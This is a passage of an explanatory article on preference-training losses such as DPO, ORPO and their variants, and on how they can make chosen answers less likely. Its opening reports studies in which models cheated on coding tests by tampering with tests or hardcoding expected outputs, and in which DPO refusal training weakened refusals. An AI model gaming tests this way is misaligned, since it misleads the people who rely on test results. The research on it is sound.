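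The models also cheated on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's apparently successful solutions that were really cheats rose from 4% to 41% after both stages of training. The models cheated differently there, mostly by writing the expected outputs directly into their programs, which suggests that they had learned something more general than one trick. These figures are less certain than the Countdown ones because they rely on a language model to recognize cheating.

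Khalifa and colleagues also tried to suppress the cheating after the contaminated imitation stage. One method reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three reductions kept cheating below 20%, and honest performance continued to improve.

Even the largest penalty leaves a cheat with more reward than a failure, which gets zero. The penalty can still work because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. If a group has four honest solutions worth 1 each, two cheats worth 0.25 each and two failures, the average is 0.5625, so GRPO makes the cheats less likely. If it has two cheats and six failures, the average is 0.0625, so GRPO makes the cheats more likely. The penalty therefore turns cheats into negative examples only where the model can already solve enough problems honestly.

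Telling the model in the prompt not to tamper with the test also suppressed cheating, but it lowered the honest success rate to zero under the stricter wording and to about 40% under the milder one. Removing the cheats from the imitation data avoided this trade-off. It required an exact check of every training answer, but only once.

### Refusal training that weakened refusals

The other way to deal with a bad behaviour is to show the model bad answers labelled as bad. Razin and colleagues tried this with DPO on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and the training made both models refuse less.

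The researchers took the requests from SORRY-Bench, using 435 of its 450 unsafe prompts. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal beat a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a general-purpose reward model picked the winner. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass over 85% of the prompts and did not try to keep the model helpful.

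The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. Training took about 12 updates, since there were roughly 370 training pairs and each update used 32.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. In one pair, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting people into a pyramid scheme, in almost the same words and with the same closing offer of other help. The pair contains no information about whether to refuse, but DPO still makes one of the refusals less likely. The other is so similar that it tends to become less likely too, and after training, the model wrote the email.

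This is the "No" over "Never" problem at full scale, with compliance in place of "Yes". Picking the winner at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, much as they did on the full dataset.

On-policy data makes this problem worse as a model gets safer. If a model refuses a given prompt with probability $r$, two independent answers include one refusal and one non-refusal with probability $2r(1-r)$. That is 50% of pairs at $r = 0.5$, 18% at $r = 0.9$ and 2% at $r = 0.99$. At high $r$, nearly all the other pairs consist of two refusals. A developer who keeps sampling new pairs as the model improves will therefore collect more and more of these two-refusal pairs, which can undo the improvement unless someone filters them out.

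### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added an NLL term on the chosen answers. The second replaced the model's own answers with human-labelled answers from SORRY-Bench, so that every pair had one refusal and one non-refusal. The third kept the model's own answers but trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which are the pairs whose answers the model represented least similarly.

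| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Didn't fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Didn't fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the NLL term |

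The last row is surprising because filtering made the model refuse more often even though the chosen refusals lost a great deal of probability. In terms of average log-probability, Gemma's became about $10^{20}$ times less likely. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals, so this likelihood displacement was benign. With the NLL term, the chosen refusals became much more likely, but the refusal rate rose less than with filtering. Judging the remedies by the log-probability of the chosen answers would have put filtering last of the three.

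The contrast in the pairs explains this better. The filter mostly kept pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal, and the easiest way to widen the margin on those pairs is to refuse more. It doesn't matter much whether the model keeps the exact wording of the recorded refusal. An NLL term preserves that wording, but it doesn't remove the many pairs from which the model learns nothing about refusing.

The comparison was fairly generous to the NLL term, since the researchers tried three weights for it and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. For Gemma, though, the best weight was the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have done better.

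The filter also reduced how much the model trained. Five percent of about 370 pairs is 18 pairs, which fit into a single update of the usual size, while the full set takes about 12 updates. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Results were similar when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, and refusals fell again when they kept more. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would show how much of this is due to the choice of pairs.

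The human-labelled pairs differ from the original ones in more than their contrast. A variety of other models wrote the answers, so the data were off-policy, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to one fifth to keep training stable. The result still shows that DPO can train a model on refusals without weakening them. None of these runs used imitation alone, so it's unclear whether imitating the refusals would have worked as well.

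### When demonstrations are enough

The starting rate of a bad behaviour largely determines how well good examples can suppress it directly. Consider one point in an answer where the model chooses between a good option and a bad one, and the bad one has probability $r$. Each imitation step on the good option moves the two scores apart by $2\eta r$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the push fades as the mistake becomes rare. When $r$ is small, $1/r$ grows by about $2\eta$ per step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the number of steps is roughly as follows:

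| Fall in the probability of the bad option | Imitation steps needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% to 1% | 510 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 4,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 45,000 |

Each further tenfold reduction in a mistake's probability takes about ten times as long, so imitation training corrects frequent mistakes well but eliminates rare ones very slowly. Its direct effect on a rare mistake is so weak that side effects from other parts of the examples can easily outweigh it. This fits the coding experiment, where the same honest solutions reduced cheating in the models that cheated a lot and increased it in GPT-4o.

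A high starting rate doesn't guarantee that imitation will help, however. OLMo-2 failed on half the requests from upset people with practical problems, and imitation didn't reduce the failures. The calculation assumes that the training examples include the point where good and bad answers start to differ. If few examples involved someone who was upset and needed practical help, the model got little practice at moving on from sympathy to advice. Imitation also strengthens whatever text or reasoning the bad answer shares with the good one.

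Penalizing the bad option directly is much faster in the same calculation. The push is proportional to $1 - r$, which stays close to 1 for a rare mistake, so a tenfold reduction takes only about 12 steps. But this assumes that every step penalizes the mistake. If the negative examples come from the model's own samples, the mistake appears in only a fraction $r$ of them, and the average push is again proportional to $r$. For rare harms, negative examples therefore have a large advantage over good ones only if someone seeks them out, for example by collecting answers from other models. Judging by the refusal experiment, the bad answer should also differ from the good one in the respect that matters.

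Longer imitation training should help suppress harmful outputs if the data are clean, since the direct push against such outputs never quite disappears. Ren and Sutherland's curves are consistent with this, because the rejected answers gained probability early and lost it later. A reader of the perfect-labels post predicted that cheating would also fall below its original level if training on the honest solutions continued long enough. This is plausible because every solution ends honestly, whatever reasoning precedes it, but with only 146 examples the model might just memorize them.

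Imitation training on contaminated data moves the model towards the mix of good and bad behaviour in its examples. A model that fits o4-mini's answers perfectly would still cheat about 1.2% of the time on similar puzzles, and training for longer can't bring it below that rate. In Countdown-Code, even a lower rate of cheating was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

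## Changes to losses and data that separate good from bad answers

Imitation training removes rare mistakes slowly, and a preference loss can make good answers less likely along with bad ones. Most proposed remedies adjust how strongly training changes the probability of the good and the bad answer. A few change which tokens count toward the loss, or what the model trains on before the preference loss is applied.

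### Adding a penalty to imitation

The oldest approach keeps imitation training and adds a penalty on text that the model should avoid. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as unlikelihood training. One early use was to stop models repeating themselves, where the unwanted tokens at each position are ones that appeared recently. If $C$ is the set of unwanted tokens and $y$ is the correct one, the loss at that position is

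$$-\log p(y) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

The unlikelihood penalty is close to zero for a token that is already unlikely. Its gradient for a single unwanted token $c$ lowers the token's score in proportion to $p(c)$, whereas a negative gradient of the kind DPO uses lowers it in proportion to $1 - p(c)$. For a token with probability 0.001, these factors are 0.001 and 0.999. Unlikelihood training therefore avoids the worst of the squeezing effect, which comes from pushing down hard on tokens that are already rare, but it also has little effect on rare mistakes. It also requires somebody to specify the unwanted tokens, which is easy for repetition but hard for a bad argument, because most of the argument's words are fine.

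Hong and colleagues wanted a penalty on whole answers that needed no such list. Their loss, ORPO, uses the odds of an answer, $\text{odds}(y) = P(y)/(1-P(y))$, where $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right)$$

ORPO needs no reference model and no separate round of imitation, so it takes less compute than DPO, but it is mostly imitation. Suppose both answers have the same length, $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. If the imitation loss is also an average over tokens, the chosen answer gets a weight of 1.08 and the rejected one 0.067, a ratio of about 16. When the two answers' gradients are equal in size, the rejected answer becomes less likely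 only if their cosine similarity is below about 0.06. The rejected answer's gradient has relatively more effect once the model has learned the chosen answers, because their gradients shrink.

Hong and colleagues argue that a minor penalty on bad answers is enough. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO, 48.4% after imitation training, and 50.6% after imitation training followed by DPO. The DPO baseline may have been poorly tuned, though, because the same recipe made Llama-2 7B produce outputs that the researchers couldn't evaluate. In the code-completion experiments described earlier, ORPO did no better than plain imitation.

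### Adding imitation to a preference loss

The opposite approach starts from DPO and adds an NLL term on the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues used

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the same pairs of correct and wrong maths solutions in several ways:

| Training | Test accuracy | Log-probability of chosen solutions |
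| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 65.2% | Rose |
| DPO | 61.8% | Fell |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3% | Fell further |
| DPO with an NLL term | 73.1% | Rose |
| Imitation, then DPO with an NLL term | 73.1% | Rose |

The margin kept growing in all four preference runs, so it can't explain the 11-point gap between DPO with and without the NLL term. Using imitation and DPO together worked much better than one after the other. Repeating the procedure three more times, with new solutions from the latest model each time, raised accuracy to 81.6%.

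The NLL term also teaches the model to solve problems, as imitation does on its own, so the correct solutions' loss of probability may not explain why DPO did badly. Starting from 55.6%, imitation alone gained 9.6 points and DPO alone gained 6.2. If these gains simply added up, the combination would reach 71.4%, only 1.7 points below the 73.1% that Pang and colleagues measured. The experiment is strong evidence that the NLL term helps on these problems, but weaker evidence that it helps by preventing displacement.

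Developers of large models have adopted the same term. NVIDIA used it for Nemotron-4 340B and Meta for Llama 3, both released in 2024.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that the NLL term can dominate training, as in the CPO example earlier. In their version of the loss, with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the NLL term adds at least ten times as much to the chosen answer's weight as the DPO term does.

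This criticism depends on whether the NLL term is divided by the length of the answer, as it is in Pang and colleagues' formula but not in Cho and colleagues'. For a 200-token solution, dividing by length reduces the NLL weight from 1 to 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the DPO part at the start. The chosen answer therefore initially gets only 1.1 times the weight of the rejected one. This ratio rises to about 1.4 once the margin has grown by 20. The same value of $\alpha$ can therefore mean a light correction or something close to pure imitation, depending on the formula. Pang and colleagues tried four values before settling on 1, and the need for this tuning is the method's main drawback.

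DPOP, the loss from the *Smaug* paper, adds a penalty that applies only while the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. Write $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^+ - r^- - \lambda \max(0, -r^+)\big)$$

DPOP's penalty raises the chosen answer's weight to $1+\lambda$ times that of the rejected answer. It discourages the chosen answer from becoming less likely but adds no extra push to make it more likely. Cho and colleagues trained a tiny network to choose among four responses to each of four prompts. For one prompt, DPOP left the chosen response almost exactly as likely as before, and both DPOP and DPO failed to suppress some responses that appeared in no preference pair.

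### Shifting weight from the rejected answer

Whether both answers move together depends on the ratio $d_w/d_l$ of their weights, so a loss can also change that ratio directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number $f$ below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^+ - f\, r^-\big)$$

This makes the ratio $1/f$. Compared with a DPO step, the change in the chosen answer's log-probability differs by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, and the change in the margin differs by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2)$. When the inner product is positive, the chosen answer ends up more likely than after a DPO step, but the margin usually grows more slowly. In the earlier example with squared norms 4 and 9 and inner product 5, setting $f$ to 0.8 stops the chosen answer's log-probability from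 falling and reduces the growth of the margin from 0.030 to 0.022. At $f = 0.5$, both answers become more likely and the margin grows by only 0.010.

Yang and colleagues evaluated an imitation-trained Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the term that affects the margin was negative for 81.7%, so the trade-off is common but not universal.

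They then trained two models with different values of $f$ and scored their answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f = 0.7$ | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f = 1$ (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

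The strongest shift did clearly worse than DPO. Moderate shifts helped Llama a little, but no fixed value beat DPO for Qwen. Qwen's best score, 7.04, came from raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1. That was the best of 16 variants, and Llama's drop of 0.3 between $f = 0.9$ and $f = 0.95$ suggests differences of this size may be noise.

In the run with $f = 0.95$, the average log-probability per token on chosen test answers was about 1.45 higher than DPO's, a very large difference over a whole answer, yet Llama's MT-Bench score was slightly lower. Yang and colleagues also had a model judge which answers were better, and DPO-Shift usually won when $f$ was close to 1. But they gave the judge the dataset's reference answer and asked it to consider closeness to it, which favours a method that keeps the chosen answers likely.

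A shift in the wrong direction did much more damage. With $f = 1.05$, which weights the rejected answer slightly more than the chosen one, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

Since no fixed ratio suits every pair, Chen and colleagues adjust it during training, a method they call reward calibration. Their target is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

which is 1.5 in the example, between the limits of 1.25 and 1.8. It amounts to dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting, an idea that Yuan and colleagues had also suggested. If $\rho$ is the cosine similarity, the chosen answer's log-probability then changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|(1-\rho)$ and the rejected answer's in proportion to $-\|g_l\|(1-\rho)$. To first order, a step on one pair can't move both answers in the same direction.

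In practice the guarantee is weaker. Measuring the full gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues estimate their lengths from the output layer or the last trainable layers. They also smooth the ratio over many steps, so a pair with unusual gradients still gets roughly the average correction. With these estimates, the correction increased the training time for Mistral-7B only from 11 hours to about 11.4.

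Reward calibration mostly rescued runs that had gone wrong. These are average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.52 | 45.78 |

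The 12-point gain for DPO was measured against an uncalibrated run that had collapsed. That model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. When the uncalibrated run had not collapsed, calibration made little difference. It did help a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, write better answers. With a DeepSeek model as the judge, the calibrated DPO version won 70.6% of comparisons with the uncalibrated one.

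### Limiting the gain from suppressing the rejected answer

DPO can always reduce its loss by making the rejected answer even rarer, whatever happens to the chosen one. Cho and colleagues remove this option by replacing the rejected answer's probability with a mixture:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \beta\, m_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

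The denominator can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred setting, reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero improves the log-ratio by only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Any further improvement has to come from making the chosen answer more likely.

This leads to a lower bound on the chosen answer's probability. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the fraction inside the logarithm can't fall below its starting value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$. Since its denominator is at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, it follows that

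$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen answer keeps at least half of its original probability. But in ordinary training, a step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on an individual pair, and then the bound no longer applies to that pair.

The bound also reduces the rejected answer's relative weight in the loss as that answer becomes less likely. The ratio of the chosen answer's weight to the rejected answer's is $1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it starts at 2 and reaches 101 once the rejected answer is a hundred times less likely than under the reference model. From then on, the loss is almost pure imitation of the chosen answer. This is harmless if the rejected answer is merely a worse summary, but it is a weakness if the aim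 is to make a dangerous text as unlikely as possible.

Cho and colleagues compared the losses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on GSM8K:

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an NLL term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

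Bounded DPO scored highest each time, but each score comes from a single training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so gaps of one or two points could easily be chance. The NLL term slightly lowered the maths score here, but it helped a lot in Pang and colleagues' experiments, which used a model 140 times the size and different training data.

SquaredPO, the loss from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changes the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. In DPO, this penalty is the average of $t \log t$ over the reference model's answers, where $t$ is an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability. The paper shows that the DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers recorded in the dataset. If some unrecorded answer has at least as high a reward as the recorded ones, which is likely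 with so many possible answers, the best solution to that problem gives every recorded answer at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ is the value of $t$ that minimizes the penalty function. For $t \log t$, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so chosen and rejected answers both lose at least 63% of their reference probability.

SquaredPO uses $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$ instead, which is smallest at $t = 1$. The loss becomes

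$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t^+}{t^+} - \beta\,\frac{\log t^-}{t^-}\right)$$

The paper proves that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. With $c = 1$, the same result still implies that recorded answers can't rise above their reference probability, and it doesn't rule out a fall. In the experiments, chosen answers lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO.

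The divisions by $t$ make the loss very sensitive to small changes. If the rejected answer falls to a thousandth of its reference probability while the chosen answer's probability stays the same, the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 69 with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.069 for DPO. SquaredPO then practically stops training on that pair, while DPO continues at almost full strength. So SquaredPO probably prevents damage partly by training less.

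The results are consistent with this. Llama 3 8B, already trained to follow instructions, learned from the Reddit summaries for up to four passes through the data. The table gives how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the model before this training:

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline, but it barely improved on the starting model. In this experiment, stopping DPO after one pass would have worked about as well. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so SquaredPO might do better with other settings.

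### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The remedies described so far treat each answer as a whole, but much of the conflict comes from tokens that both answers share. Yuan and colleagues suggested learning a sparse mask that limits the preference loss to the few tokens that matter most for the comparison. Deng and colleagues' method for GRPO is similarly selective, sparing the correct steps in wrong answers.

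*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a simple version of this, in which Meta excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the DPO loss on both answers. With those tokens included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers suspected that the loss was pushing the probability of the same tokens up and down at once. Masking formatting tokens takes little effort because developers know in advance which tokens they are. Masking shared content is harder because a word can be harmless in one answer and part of the mistake in another.

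### Imitating the rejected answers first

Filtering by CHES score removes troublesome pairs before preference training. Ren and Sutherland instead keep the pairs and train the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO as usual.

It seems perverse to teach a model the bad answers first, but squeezing is weaker when the penalized answer is already fairly likely. Take the earlier example, in which options A, B and C had probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a penalty on C also reduced B to 0.14. Suppose that imitation first raises C to 0.4 and lowers A to 0.4:

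| Option | Before the penalty on C | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The penalty now makes B more likely. C ends up with a higher probability than the 0.02 it fell to under the same penalty in the earlier example, so suppressing it takes more DPO training.

As predicted, Ren's training curves show that other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO when the model had first imitated both the good and bad answers. Ren also used ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare answers from the two versions, and reports that the extra imitation helped. However, some of the benefit could come from doubling the number of texts in the first stage. Imitating a second set of good answers instead of the bad ones would be a useful control.

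Ren justifies the method partly by noting that both answers in a pair are often reasonable. In safety data they aren't, so the method would begin by training the model on harmful text. This could be risky, because in the Countdown-Code experiments, later reinforcement learning amplified cheating that the model had learned from fewer than 200 examples in the imitation data. DPO penalizes the harmful answers afterwards, but it might not remove everything the model learned from them.

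### Better answers with falling probabilities

Most of these methods assume that the chosen answers should stay likely. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where a model improved while the chosen answers became less likely.

In each of several training rounds, a model wrote new instructions and several answers to each. A separate ranking model picked the best and worst answers, and the first model trained on those pairs. Right and wrong answers from the same model are hard to separate because they are so similar. On a standard measure of sentence similarity, the two answers in a pair scored 0.86 when the model had written both, compared with 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback. Plain DPO also made the answers longer and longer, which can raise a judge's ratings without making the answers better.

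Shen and colleagues changed the margin that the loss asks for:

$$L_{\alpha\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The loss requires a wider margin than DPO does when the reference model already ranks the chosen answer higher, and a narrower one when it ranks the rejected answer higher. The narrower margin limits the damage from pairs that the ranking model got wrong. The two answers still have equal weights, so nothing in the loss stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during training, but the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model did better on tests of open-ended conversation, with much shorter answers than under SimPO.

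The probability of the chosen answers may fall because they were only the best that the previous version of the model had written, and a better model should write something else. The earlier KL argument also applies quite directly, because the model wrote these answers itself. A fall is more likely to do harm in maths, where few alternatives are correct.

Shen and colleagues still worried that such a rapid fall could make training unstable, so they added an NLL term. The combined loss, AIPO, which also changes the target margin, reduced the fall and gave clearly better results for answers of the same length. Adding the NLL term to plain DPO, without the margin change, had only a marginal effect, although Pang and colleagues gained 11 points on maths from the same term.

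Im and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with several losses. Their own loss, N-DPO, is the modified version of DPO mentioned earlier. It divides log-probabilities by length and adds this penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2$$

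Here $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The penalty allows the chosen answer to gain what the rejected one loses, but resists both falling together. The table shows the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 and the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Win rate | Change in knowledge and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | |
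| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 |
| DPOP | 15.9% | +1.4 |
| DPO with an NLL term | 4.1% | +0.5 |

Under N-DPO the chosen answers kept roughly the same probability, and the model improved on both measures. DPOP and the NLL term also favour the chosen answers, but both left the model writing worse answers than before training. The source of the chosen answers probably matters. UltraFeedback's come from a mixture of other models, and Llama 3.1 may already have written better ones, in which case imitating them would make it worse. Pang and colleagues' NLL term, by contrast, reinforced solutions known to be correct, nearly all of them in the model's own style.

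Some of N-DPO's advantage over DPO may come from dividing by length. But when Im and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only that division, performance was worse, so the penalty also helps.
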